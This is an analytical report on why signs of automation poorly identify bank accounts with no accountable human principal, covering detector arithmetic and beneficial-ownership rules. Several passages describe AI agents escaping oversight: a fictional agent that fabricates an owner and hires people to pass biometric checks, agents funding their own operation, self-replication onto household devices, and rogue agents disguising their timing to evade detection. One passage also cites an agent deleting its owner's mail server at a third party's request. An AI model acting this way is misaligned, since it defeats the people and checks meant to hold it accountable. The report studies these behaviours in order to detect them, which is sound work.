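# Detecting automation versus detecting the absence of an accountable human principal

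## Automation and accountability are separate properties

In most countries, banks and payment firms must by law identify each customer and watch for accounts used for fraud, money laundering or sanctions evasion. These duties were developed for human customers and the companies that humans run. AI agents now trade, shop, sell services and pay bills. They are programs built on a language model that choose and carry out steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Financial supervisors and researchers have begun to ask what happens if such a program gathers and spends money with no human in charge of it.

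A firm needs to know whether some identifiable human directs an account, can stop it and answers for it. Signs that software runs the account are little help in determining this, because software runs many accounts lawfully, and the number is growing. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a report from the internet firm Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, and a 2025 survey in which 42% of consumers said they would let AI do all their shopping in at least one product category.

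### Two accounts with the same log

Suppose software manages a manufacturer's treasury account. Every night it collects the subsidiaries' balances, pays the invoices that match a purchase order, settles the cloud-computing bill and moves the surplus into a money-market fund. Now suppose a consultant has an account run by an AI agent, which he set up to sell market analysis to subscribers. The agent collects the fees, pays for its own computing and puts the rest into a similar fund. The consultant stopped answering messages last winter, and nobody has looked at the agent since.

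The manufacturer's and the consultant's transaction logs look much the same. Both show evenly spaced payments at three in the morning, sent through a programming interface, with almost no typing errors. An analyst looking for signs of automation will find them in both. When the analyst telephones, nobody answers at the consultant's number, but a treasurer answers at the manufacturer's. The treasurer explains the payment and can suspend the software that afternoon, and the company bears the loss if it has overpaid a supplier.

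The consultant's log also did not change on the day he left. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about agents that outlive their owners, notes that a blockchain wallet's key does not expire when its holder dies, and that the network cannot tell a dead owner from an inactive one. A bank is better placed because it can write to or telephone the customer and freeze the account, but it still has to look outside the log to learn whether the customer is alive.

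### What makes a principal accountable

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent, human or software, acts. The operator is whoever deploys and runs an AI agent. The two are often the same party, but if a company runs shopping agents for thousands of customers, the company is the operator and each customer is the principal for his or her own purchases. When several parties are involved, responsibility can be disputed. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge, and leaves open whether responsibility should fall on the owner, the user who triggered the act or the organisation that deployed the agent.

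The consultant's agent still has all its passwords, but valid credentials do not settle such disputes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the permission was validly given.

An accountable principal must meet four conditions. Someone must be able to identify the principal. A court or regulator must be able to serve papers on the principal and enforce an order. The principal must be able to direct the activity and stop it. The principal must also bear the consequences, including the losses. If the principal is an organisation, some of the humans behind it must meet these conditions, because otherwise registration alone would be enough.

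The literature covers most of these pieces, but in separate works. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) uses "addressability" to describe an entity that others can identify, communicate with and subject to consequences. This leaves out control, which is part of a test by the legal scholar Lior, reported in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026). The test identifies the principal by asking who was involved, who had the power to supervise and who could directly control what the AI did. Used alone, it would accept a person who controls everything from a country where no court can reach him.

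An accountable principal must have something to lose, but the loss can be limited. A shareholder in a limited company can lose only their stake, and nobody calls the company unaccountable for that. The condition fails when the person who decides has nothing at risk. For cases where the owner is out of reach, Leibo and colleagues draw on maritime law, which lets a court arrest the ship and sell it to pay a claim. A firm can similarly freeze a bank balance without finding anyone. This may compensate a victim, but it doesn't locate a person who could have prevented the harm. An account with plenty of seizable money can therefore still be unaccountable, meaning that no accountable principal can be found for it, whatever name is on file.

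Automation enters none of the four conditions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, keep the two ideas apart in their glossary. Autonomy is how independently an agent acts without human intervention, while governance is the set of arrangements through which a principal directs and oversees its agents and remains accountable for what they do. An agent can score high on the first under very strict governance. Setting the two properties against each other gives four kinds of account:

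| | An accountable principal stands behind it | No accountable principal can be found |
|---|---|---|
| **Software makes the payments** | The manufacturer's treasury account | The vanished consultant's agent, still trading |
| **A person makes the payments by hand** | A shopkeeper who pays her suppliers from her phone | An account in a false name, whose user types in every transfer |

A search for automation flags the manufacturer but misses the false-name account. A fraudster opens that account with a stolen passport and operates it himself from a laptop, so its activity shows typing errors and lunch breaks. He directs the account and could stop it at any moment, but the bank cannot name him, the courts cannot reach him, and his victims bear the losses.

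The table's rows are also less distinct than they look. A person may approve a batch of agent-prepared payments with one tap. Agents can also direct people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) examines AI agents that hire human "taskers" and finds that the hiring makes it even harder to say who is responsible. If a tasker types in transfers on an agent's instructions, the log shows human activity even though no accountable human is behind the decisions.

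### Five ways accountability fails

Unaccountable accounts have different histories, and a check that catches one kind can pass another without difficulty.

In the purest case, software opened the account and no person asked for it. This is hard to bring about within the regulated system. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) follows a hypothetical "Orphan AI", built by a company called Parent, that tries to set up its own firm. Existing rules do not let it establish a corporation without legal persons to oversee the management, although it might in theory form a partnership or a limited liability company without members. Parent is responsible for Orphan AI as long as it does what Parent programmed it to do. That responsibility ends only if the law changes, the AI founds its own entity, and the entity then acts in ways that Parent could neither foresee nor prevent. Software can more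 easily hold a crypto wallet without a human principal, because nobody has to verify an identity and whoever or whatever holds the key controls the funds.

More often, probably, the file correctly records a human who has since died or left, and is now out of date. Hu and Fangting list three versions: the owner dies, the owner loses the keys, or the owner is a collective whose members drift away. An owner who has lost the keys may be alive, known to the bank and fully exposed to the losses, yet unable to stop the agent. Only one of the four conditions has failed, but the account is still out of control. After a death, however, an executor or heir can restore accountability by taking charge of the agent, so the outcome depends on how long the gap lasts and whether anybody knows there is an agent to inherit.

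The human owner on record may also be invented, with a name, documents and perhaps a face that belong to no real person or are pieced together from several. In the last stage of Hu and Fangting's fictional scenario, an agent buys identity credentials, hires people to pass the biometric checks and registers itself under an owner it has made up. The paperwork is perfect, but the official handling the case remarks, "We have been unable to arrange a meeting with the owner." The scenario was written to find the weak point in a rule that every agent must have a human owner, and it is not evidence that any agent has done this. The weak point is real, however, because requiring a human owner on record creates an incentive to fabricate one.

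A nominee, by contrast, is a real person who has lent her name to an account that someone or something else controls. She has a genuine passport and a real address, and she will come to the branch if the bank asks. She passes the tests of identity and legal reach, and a court may well make her pay, but she cannot direct the account or, in many cases, explain it.

Finally, the real controller may be hidden behind layers of companies, a borrowed login or a false name. A human directs the activity and takes the profit, but is hard to identify and reach. Rules on beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control an account, address this problem. Nominees and hidden controllers often turn up in the same account, with the nominee acting as a front for the controller. They are still worth separating, because a bank that has exposed a nominee does not yet know whether a person or an ownerless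 agent was giving the instructions, and further investigation can lead to a name only if it was a person.

### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two meanings of "identifying an AI". Thin identity means tying each action of an AI to a human principal. Thick identity means telling AI agents apart by sorting models, copies and sub-agents into lasting units, each with coherent goals.

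In their example, a user lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI comes to his door because one of these AIs used a defence contractor's network. The logs contain an agent that no one claims, and the small agents no longer exist. The thin question is which human sent the agent responsible. The thick question is how many agents there were, and which of them shared the goal that led to the intrusion.

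They hold that thin identity is necessary for any inquiry into fault, since a court cannot ask whether a user was careless until it knows whose agent acted. They compare it to the identity checks in banking. They expect resistance because anyone who makes or uses AI agents risks liability, so even people who have done nothing wrong would prefer their agents' acts to be hard to trace. Starting a new copy of an AI is also far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a company.

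Arbel and colleagues give two reasons why thin identity is not enough. The first is practical, since the principal may be dead, abroad, hard to find or too poor to pay. The second, which they consider deeper, applies even to a solvent principal who is present in court. People delegate to agents to avoid making every decision themselves, so they cannot foresee or watch every decision, and punishing them will not prevent what they had no way to prevent. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a legal system in which only Wal-Mart could be held liable after one of its employees went on a murderous rampage. Such a system would also need a way to deter the employee. They therefore want sanctions that fall on AI agents directly, such as the loss of their assets. These sanctions have to fall on the right agent, because an identical twin who doesn't care that the other always takes the blame has no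 reason to behave. They propose a new kind of company that humans own and AIs run.

The strength of this second argument depends on whether AI agents respond to legal incentives roughly as firms do, and on whether existing law is inadequate. Hadfield and colleagues are less sure that it is inadequate, noting that tort, property and company law can already assign responsibility for what agents do. They also note that legal personhood might let people shift their own liability onto an agent.

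The practical argument matters more for a bank, and it shows that thin identity is a weaker standard than an accountable principal. The consultant's agent has a thin identity because every payment traces back to one named man, but that man is absent. Thick identity has a narrower use in banking. If one agent runs forty accounts under forty names, or opens a new account each time the bank closes one, the bank needs to recognise that it is dealing with the same agent.

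### Why money matters to an AI outside human control

An AI model needs computing power to run, and computing power normally costs money. An agent that can earn and spend can therefore keep running after its operator has lost interest or disappeared. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call agents that sustain and extend themselves this way "self-sovereign". *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, tests whether AI systems can copy themselves, and acquiring resources is one of the four areas it covers. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that mere access to cryptocurrency should count as a dangerous capability.

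An AI that runs on hijacked devices pays no bills and needs no account, so even good financial checks block only one of several ways an AI could operate without an accountable human. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at the AI company Anthropic which suggest that small models may be months away from being able to spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes. One small model got itself or a similar model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested.

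### Customer due diligence and the weight of a sign

Financial firms already check who their customers are and who stands behind them, a process called customer due diligence or "know your customer". In the United States, for example, a bank opening an account for an individual generally has to obtain a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the person is. For a company, the bank must also identify the people who own or control it. The bank then monitors the account and asks questions when the activity does not fit what it knows about the customer.

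The opening checks mainly cover two of the four conditions for an accountable principal, identity and legal reach, and only at one date. The consultant passed honestly, but a passport doesn't show whether its holder can switch off a piece of software or will still be around next year.

Any further check produces signs, and some should change the bank's estimate more than others. The likelihood ratio measures this as a sign's frequency among the cases the bank is looking for, divided by its frequency among all other cases. The odds after seeing the sign are the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio, so a sign with a ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged.

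Suppose a payment firm has 10,000 accounts, of which 10 are unaccountable (all figures here are invented). An automation marker, meaning any observable sign that software is carrying out the actions, appears on 9 of those 10 and on 30% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 3. The firm flags 3,006 accounts to catch 9, so the chance that a flagged account is unaccountable is 0.3%, up from 0.1% before flagging. Suppose the firm instead asks every customer for a conversation with the person in charge, and within a month nobody has responded for 8 of the 10 and for 2% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is then 40, and the firm flags about 208 accounts to catch 8, or just under 4%. Failure to respond is a far better sign than automation, but about 25 of every 26 flagged customers are still accountable and didn't respond because they were ill, travelling or careless with their post.

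The share of ordinary accounts that show an automation marker also limits how well the marker can identify unaccountable accounts. If 30% of ordinary accounts show it, its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 100 divided by 30, or about 3.3, even if every unaccountable account shows it. If 90% do, the limit is about 1.1. False-name accounts that people run by hand lower the ratio further. If the marker appears on only 5 of the 10 unaccountable accounts and on 60% of the rest, the ratio is 0.83, so an account with the marker is slightly less likely than the average account to be unaccountable.

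## What automation detectors can and cannot tell a bank

A bank can look for signs of automation in how fast requests arrive, how regular the gaps between them are and whether the account is ever quiet. It can also track the path a session takes through the app, the typing and mouse movements, and how soon a failed payment is retried. It can examine the device, browser and network connection, and check whether an instruction came through a programming interface. Some software identifies itself. If the bank is looking for an ownerless agent, meaning an AI agent that humans have stopped directing or never directed, the usefulness of a flag depends largely on how many lawful customers trigger the same detector.

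### How much automation is ordinary

Hadfield and colleagues cite the best-known figure, that more than half of internet traffic is non-human. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report it for Cloudflare in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. Cloudflare's network carries more than a fifth of the web, and the company also sells website owners tools for controlling bots. The figure appears to count only requests for web pages. The trade news site PPC Land, using Cloudflare's data, puts bots at 57.4% of page requests in the week ending 5 June 2026. The share is much lower when the count includes everything a browser fetches, such as images and scripts. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), also based on Cloudflare's data, puts bots at 35.5% of all web requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier.

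A count of requests is also not a count of customers, because much of this traffic comes from crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk and don't hold bank accounts. In June 2026, 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify were for training AI models. Agents that click links and fill in forms are closer to what a bank would encounter. Fortune (2026) reported that, by the security firm HUMAN Security's count, traffic from these agents grew almost eightyfold in a year, but training crawlers still made up 67.5% of all AI-driven traffic.

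Payments by AI agents are still rare. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa has nearly 50 AI partners in live operation and expects to double that number within months. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expects the business to remain "very small" through 2027 compared with the rest of the company. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its last financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. In July, Mastercard cited an estimate that agents mediate 0.4% of the world's e-commerce transactions by number and 0.2% by value, which would make the average agent purchase about half the size of the average online purchase. Visa expects automatic payment of business invoices to be among the first uses to catch on.

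The share of payments made by agents can differ widely from the share of accounts that show agent activity. Suppose every customer makes 50 online purchases a year and agents make 0.4% of all purchases. Agent activity will appear in 0.4% of accounts if a few customers delegate every purchase, but in about 18% if the agent purchases are spread at random. The result also depends on what the bank counts as automation, because older software has been moving money for decades through payroll runs, standing orders and bookkeeping packages that pay suppliers on the due date. A bank that includes this software will find automation in a large part of its business accounts, but it will find little for now if it counts only AI agents.

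### Authorised agents in a fraud system

Fraud systems already encounter lawful agents, and people in the industry describe two opposite mistakes in handling them. The first is to treat the agent as an attacker. Sumsub, an identity verification firm, said in January 2026 that most platforms regard automation as inherently suspicious and block it by default (*Sumsub Adds AI Agent Verification to Know Your Agent Framework*, PYMNTS). PYMNTS, a payments news outlet, had reported that month that agents work continuously, retry efficiently and keep trying to complete a purchase. Without proof of who sent the agent and what it may do, this behavior looks like a bot attack or a stolen account. Card issuers that can't explain the volume of activity tend to decline more payments.

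A bank can also mistake an agent for the customer. Older bots can be recognized by their timing, their navigation and the fact that they do not run on the customer's device, according to Digital Transactions (2026). Agents do not behave like those bots, and Faulkner, a specialist quoted in the magazine, says the banks he works with cannot reliably tell a customer from an agent acting for that customer. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports a similar diagnosis from two industry leaders, who said at a banking conference in June that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

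The two complaints, that agents look like bot attacks and that they look like their owners, probably describe different agents. An agent that runs on a rented server and sends rapid requests resembles an attack, while one that works in the browser on the customer's laptop has the customer's device and connection. If so, a detector is likely to flag agents based on where they run, which has little to do with whether anyone is in charge of them.

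These claims come from vendors, conference speakers and the trade press, and none is a measured error rate. Sumsub also sells a remedy for the problem it describes. The direction of the errors is still plausible, and it matters because a bank that blocks a customer's authorised shopping agent penalises someone it can name and telephone. The vanished consultant's agent may pass as the consultant if he left it running in a browser on his home computer.

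### The same detector in two markets

An example with assumed numbers can show how much ordinary automation weakens a detector. Suppose a bank has 10 million accounts, 100 of them run by ownerless agents. Its detector flags 95% of automated accounts and 1% of accounts that people operate by hand. Ownerless agents are software, so the detector flags 95 of their 100 accounts.

Suppose that 1% of the lawful accounts are automated, or about 100,000. The detector flags 95,000 of these. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 9.9 million manual accounts, or 99,000. The total is about 194,000 lawful accounts, or 1.94% of them. The likelihood ratio is 95% divided by 1.94%, or about 49. A flag is therefore strong evidence by most standards, but only about one flagged account in 2,000 belongs to an ownerless agent, because there are so few of them.

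If half of the lawful accounts are automated, the same detector flags 4.75 million of those and 50,000 manual ones, 4.8 million in all. The likelihood ratio falls to about 2. With *a* for the automated share of lawful accounts, the general formula for this detector is

likelihood ratio = 0.95 / (0.95*a* + 0.01(1 − *a*)).

| Lawful accounts that are automated | Lawful accounts flagged | Likelihood ratio | Flagged accounts per ownerless agent caught |
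|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 194,000 | 49 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 1.04 million | 9 | 10,900 |
| 50% | 4.8 million | 2 | 50,500 |
| 90% | 8.56 million | 1.1 | 90,100 |

The detector works as well in the bottom row as in the top one. When half of the lawful accounts are automated, about 99% of the accounts it flags really are run by software, but the bank no longer needs to know whether software runs an account. A better detector would help little, since even a perfect one would raise the ratio in the third row only from 1.98 to 2.

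The workload changes as well. If an analyst needs twenty minutes for each flagged account and works 1,600 hours a year, clearing 194,000 flags takes about 40 analysts a year. Clearing 4.8 million takes 1,000 analysts to find the same 95 agents. Twenty minutes with the transaction log would not be enough to resolve a flag, because the consultant's log and the manufacturer's look alike.

### Agents that keep office hours

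The example assumes that ownerless agents show the markers as readily as everyone else's software. There is reason to doubt this, though the evidence is expert opinion. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked how outside observers could detect AI systems operating beyond human control. They interviewed 14 practitioners anonymously, from fields such as AI security, cyber defence and the tracking of weapons proliferation. From the interviews and the literature, they drew up a list of 12 observable traces and rated each one's value for detection. They rated five high, six medium and one low. The low rating went to continuous activity at a non-human pace, such as software contributions that go on for days or posts less than a millisecond apart, because they judged that an agent can easily mimic a human pace.

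Three of the experts discussed timing in detail, and each distrusted it for a different reason. A cybersecurity practitioner described a long-running arms race. Defenders noticed that automated attacks lacked jitter, the small irregularities in human timing. Attackers then added random delays, and defenders tried to recognise the algorithms that generated them. A researcher in threat modelling expected a rogue AI to disguise its timing by working in the daytime and pausing overnight. An AI safety researcher thought an agent might have nothing to disguise, because without a deadline it can split a large task into ordinary steps and take them at an ordinary speed.

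The safety researcher's argument fits banking particularly well. Attacking a computer network may take thousands of actions, but an account that receives subscription payments and pays six bills a month has hardly any timing pattern to analyse. The payment log of an ownerless agent with modest expenses could look like a person's even if the agent did nothing to disguise its activity.

Bollinger and colleagues conclude that timing may still catch crude or early agents but cannot be the main basis of a detection system. The evidence for this is thin, since it consists of three opinions, and they did not test any trace on a real case because they knew of no confirmed one. The interviewees also did not all agree, and elsewhere the study lists round-the-clock activity among the anomalies that could be useful. Still, randomising a delay takes a few lines of code, so timing's low rating is hard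 to dispute for any agent that has a reason to hide.

Lawful agents mostly have no such reason to hide, so mimicry can make the detector misleading as well as less sensitive. Suppose ownerless agents hide well enough that the detector catches only 20% of them, while lawful software behaves as before. If 1% of lawful accounts are automated, the likelihood ratio drops from 49 to about 10. If half are automated, it drops to about 0.4, which means the detector flags lawful accounts at a higher rate than ownerless ones and sends analysts to the wrong customers.

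One software engineer in the study argued that it would be "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, because both use the same devices, interfaces and access channels. An engineer who builds AI products also told the researchers that an agent running on a consumer's own machine leaves the same traces as the person who normally uses it, which supports Faulkner's account of the banks. The advice that followed was to treat agents like human actors in detection and to apply existing security practices for people. Bollinger and colleagues similarly write that their own list of technical traces is useful for identifying patterns that would deserve investigation whether a person or a program had produced them.

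Plenty of software makes no effort to look human and is easy to detect, so "futile" is too strong as a general verdict. It may well be right for agents that use a customer's own browser or are designed to pass for human. Nobody knows how often detectors succeed against such agents, partly because the data are missing. According to the cybersecurity practitioner, the teams that defend company networks do not record whether an attack involved AI, because this makes no difference to stopping it. The 95% in the worked example is therefore a generous assumption.

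The experts had more confidence in signs in what an AI produces. One is excessive thoroughness, as when an attacker disguises an entire body of code although hiding one function would do. Another is a mismatch between great skill and a trivial goal. These signs are meant to distinguish an AI acting on its own from a person misusing one, so they are more relevant to the bank's problem than timing is. But they appear in code and text, and a payment contains little more than an amount, a payee and a date. Thoroughness is also no reason for suspicion in finance software, because a treasurer wants every cent reconciled each night.

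Of the leads in the study, network traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models inspired the most confidence, because an agent that depends on such a model must contact one of them for every step of its reasoning. A bank does not see this traffic, though it may see an account's payments to those companies. So many lawful businesses now make such payments that the base-rate problem applies here too. An agent might also avoid paying by misusing someone else's computing power. Bollinger and colleagues leave the financial traces of autonomous agents to future research.

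### The case for separating humans from machines

Qu and colleagues, who study agents that could pay for their own operation, nevertheless recommend telling humans from non-humans in sensitive settings. They suggest using CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep software out, or requiring a person to complete a step. They would also make fully automated participation more costly. They reason that most regulation applies to a place or a named party, and an agent that can move between hosting companies and countries may have neither a fixed location nor a named party responsible for it. It would still be software, so a rule about automation would apply to it wherever it went, even if nobody ever found out who had started it.

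A bank could argue, more practically, that the detector is useful if it narrows the search enough to make the next check affordable, even if it identifies no one. Every ownerless agent is automated, so the bank can first set aside the accounts that people operate by hand. In the first row of the table, this cuts the search from 10 million accounts to 194,000 and loses only 5 of the 100 agents.

Suppose the bank next asks to speak to the person in charge of each account and, as assumed earlier, gets no answer from 80% of the unaccountable accounts and 2% of the others, whether automated or manual. Without a detector, the bank contacts 10 million customers, and about 200,000 do not answer, including 80 ownerless agents. If it uses the detector first and 1% of lawful accounts are automated, it contacts 194,000 customers, which avoids 98% of the contacts. About 3,960 do not answer, and 76 of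 these, or one in 52, are ownerless agents. If half of lawful accounts are automated, the bank contacts 4.8 million customers, which avoids only roughly half of the contacts, and about one in 1,260 of those who do not answer is an ownerless agent.

The argument is sound where automation is rare, and according to the payment figures, AI agents are still rare. A bank that could tell them apart from payroll software would currently be near the top of the table. This advantage will shrink as customers adopt the agents that Visa and its partners are building. It also depends on ownerless agents not hiding that they are automated. Customers who have handed all their payments to software may also be slower to answer messages, which would leave more innocent people among those who don't reply.

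If a bank sets aside manually operated accounts, it also excludes accounts that fraudsters run by hand under false names. This is acceptable if the bank is worried only about ownerless agents, but not if it is looking for every kind of unaccountable account.

Unlike a background detector, CAPTCHAs and steps that require a human demand proof at the moment of a transaction. Bollinger and colleagues note that agents can operate ordinary browsers and pass such checks. Qu and colleagues describe a website, RentaHuman, where agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world, and an agent could presumably hire someone to solve a CAPTCHA as well. The bank would then know that a human was briefly present, but not whether that person has any authority over the account or would bear its losses. Extra charges for automated access have a similar weakness, because the manufacturer's treasury software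 would pay them too.

Honest customers would also bear part of the burden. Hadfield and colleagues warn of friction for people who have to prove that they are not AI agents, and that severe limits on agents' access to payment systems would drive agents towards cryptocurrency, where there is less oversight. Qu and colleagues already expect self-sustaining agents to rely on cryptocurrency, since an agent has no natural-person identity to show a bank. By their account, the identity check is mainly what keeps such agents out of banks, and it applies to automated and manual accounts alike. Separating humans from machines might help where no identity check exists, but it adds less at a bank, mostly against agents that have borrowed or invented an identity and do not behave like its owner.

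### Where the markers still help

A marker becomes much more informative when it contradicts something the customer has told the bank. In the earlier market where half of the lawful accounts are automated, suppose the bank asks every customer whether software operates the account. About 5 million say no, but 2% of them use software and forgot or did not bother to mention it. Among the accounts declared manual, the detector flags 95,000 that use software and 49,000 that people run by hand, or 2.9% in total. For an ownerless agent that has declared itself a human customer, the likelihood ratio is 95% divided by 2.9%, or about 33, compared with 2 across all of the bank's accounts.

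The detector is the same as before, so the improvement comes from the declaration, which removes most lawful automation from the comparison. If all 100 ownerless agents had declared themselves manual, still only about one in 1,500 flagged accounts would belong to one of them. But the bank can now ask the customer a specific, inoffensive question: the account appears to use software, so who set it up, and can that person switch it off? Most will answer that they installed an assistant, and the bank can correct its file. An agent that declares itself automated avoids a contradiction between its declaration and its detected behavior, but it then has to show whose agent it is.

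Few banks may be ready to do this. According to American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*, many are still debating what customers' agents may do on their systems, including whether an agent may fill in an application. Until a bank has a policy and has asked customers whether they are using an agent, a customer who uses one without saying so has not contradicted any declaration. Website operators have had longer to get used to bots that identify themselves. Cloudflare's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* separates bots from humans, but Cloudflare also keeps a list of "verified" bots, such as those of search engines, which usually identify themselves and which its staff approve by hand. A program on that list is fully automated and has a known operator.

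A bank can also call a customer when her account's behaviour changes. If she has typed her own transfers for eleven years and a script begins sending them at night, someone may have stolen her password, or she may have bought an assistant. The bank uses her past behaviour as the declaration, so it doesn't matter how many other customers use software. However, this check would not have exposed the consultant's agent, because its log did not change when he left.

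Markers can also help connect accounts. Bollinger and colleagues report that agents may favour particular domain names and cloud providers or leave recognisable quirks of language, such as misplaced emojis in routine system messages. If forty accounts under forty names share an unusual combination of markers, a single agent may be behind them. The combination has to be unusual, because thousands of unrelated customers will use the same commercial assistant and their accounts will share its quirks. One interviewee pointed out that agents increasingly write their own infrastructure for each deployment, which leaves no common signature.

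Fraud teams will keep their detectors for the attacks they built them to stop, such as programs that try thousands of stolen passwords or card numbers. Speed is part of the harm in these attacks, and the bank can block them without knowing who is behind them. For other activity, the bank can use a flag to decide what to ask next. Sumsub says its product first establishes whether activity is automated, then estimates the risk, and asks for proof that a real, authorised person is present only when the risk is high. With this approach, the manufacturer's software would trigger the flag every night, but the bank would phone the treasurer only when a payment went somewhere new.

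## Checking who owns and benefits from the account

A bank can telephone the manufacturer's treasurer only because it knows who is behind the company. When a customer is a company, the bank looks for its beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. This search works the same way whether software or a person makes the payments, so the spread of automation does not make it less useful. However, the bank can find a name even when nobody is in charge, and it can fail to find one for an ordinary business.

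### From shareholders to a name

Most countries follow the standard of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. The bank first looks for any human whose stake in the company reaches a threshold, usually 25%. Stakes held through other companies count, so the bank multiplies the percentages along each chain and adds up the results for each person.

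If nobody reaches the threshold, or if the largest owner does not seem to be in charge, the bank looks for someone who controls the company in another way. That person might have the right to appoint the directors, for example, or a loan contract that gives them a veto over spending. If the bank still finds nobody, it records the name of a senior manager.

Suppose a company called Alder sells market analysis through an AI agent and applies for an account. A holding company, Birch, owns 60% of Alder, and another, Cedar, owns 40%. Three investors own Birch: Ana (30%), Ben (30%) and Carla (40%). Four other people own Cedar in equal shares.

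| Shareholder | Route to Alder | Share of Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% of Birch's 60% | 18% |
| Ben | 30% of Birch's 60% | 18% |
| Carla | 40% of Birch's 60% | 24% |
| Each of Cedar's four owners | 25% of Cedar's 40% | 10% |

No one's stake reaches 25%, so the bank checks who controls Alder. Birch can outvote Cedar, so whoever controls Birch controls Alder. But none of Birch's three shareholders has a majority, and the bank finds no agreement among them. They bought their shares as an investment and have never given an instruction. The bank therefore records Alder's managing director, Dan, who signs the yearly accounts for a small fee. Dan does not have the passwords to the agent, which an engineer set up before leaving the company. The bank's file now lists one verified director and seven verified investors, none of whom directs the agent.

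Ana and Ben together hold 60% of Birch, so they could replace Dan and have his successor close the account, but they would first have to learn that something was wrong. If Carla also held one of the four stakes in Cedar, her total would be 34%, which is above the threshold, and the bank would record her as the beneficial owner, but she would know no more about the agent than before.

Suppose that seven cousins inherit a bakery with the same pattern of holdings and hire a manager to run it. The bank does the same calculation and again records the manager, who this time does decide what the company pays for. The bakery and Alder therefore look alike in the bank's records. The bank can record some of the difference by noting that it listed the manager only because it found no owner, and by asking him whether he can stop the payments.

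### The rules in the United States, Britain and the European Union

A 2021 US law created a federal register of beneficial owners, but in March 2025 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, exempted all companies formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business there still have to report, and they can leave out any owners who are US persons. State records provide little of the missing information. Arbel and colleagues note that many states let a limited liability company (LLC) form without disclosing its owners. In Delaware and Wyoming, the founding document needs little more than the company's name and the details of its registered agent, the local representative who accepts legal papers for it.

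American banks must still identify everyone who owns 25% or more of most company customers. They must also identify one person with significant responsibility for running the company, even when they have found an owner. A bank may generally rely on what the customer tells it about ownership unless it has reason to doubt it, and for a domestic company it now has no federal record to check the answer against.

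Britain has had a public register of "people with significant control" since 2016. It covers anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise has significant influence or control. Since 18 November 2025, new directors and newly registered controllers have had to verify their identity, and the registrar phased in the duty for existing ones over the following year. Every company must also have at least one human director. Dan would pass verification, because it links a name to a living person without establishing that this person runs the company.

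The European Union adopted a regulation in 2024 that applies from July 2027. It sets the threshold at 25% or more and lets the European Commission lower it to 15% for riskier kinds of company, which would add Ana, Ben and Carla to Alder's file. Firms will have to examine control alongside ownership rather than afterwards. If a company has no identifiable beneficial owner, it must say so and justify the statement, and its senior managers are recorded as managers. This helps here because an analyst opening Alder's file would see at once that nobody had found an owner.

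Outsiders can seldom check who owns and benefits from an account. The EU's highest court struck down general public access to ownership registers in 2022, so journalists and campaigners now have to show a legitimate interest to see them. *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), an article in the anti-money-laundering magazine ACAMS Today, reports that only a few of the more than 140 jurisdictions in a 2025 index offered public registers of beneficial owners.

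### Customers who did not exist

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers to test how firms that set up companies for clients apply such rules. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. Each email came from an invented consultant who wanted a company and confidentiality. The researchers varied the consultants' apparent identities, so that some looked harmless while others suggested corruption or the financing of terrorism.

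Firms did not ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the international standard more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The firms were somewhat more careful with customers who appeared to be linked to terrorism, but often ignored other obvious risks.

These percentages describe replies, and many firms never answered. Some may have stayed silent because the request looked suspicious, in which case the figures overstate the share of firms that would have sold an anonymous company. A firm that offered one by email might still have asked for a passport before completing the sale. The data are also more than a decade old. Even so, the experiment closely resembles the case of an ownerless agent, because the customers did not exist and the researchers contacted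 firms only by email, as an AI agent could.

In *Banking Bad?*, the same researchers later approached banks around the world for company accounts, again varying how risky the customer appeared. The banks responded in much the same way to customers who looked risky and those who looked safe. The study measured replies to enquiries rather than accounts opened, so it cannot show how many invented customers would succeed in opening one. It does cast doubt on the idea that banks scrutinise riskier customers more closely.

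Registers have had similar trouble. In *The Companies We Keep* (2018), the campaign group Global Witness analysed Britain's register, which then covered about 4 million companies and accepted entries without verifying anyone's identity. It found 4,000 beneficial owners under the age of two, and five people who supposedly controlled more than 6,000 companies between them. More than 335,000 companies declared that they had no beneficial owner.

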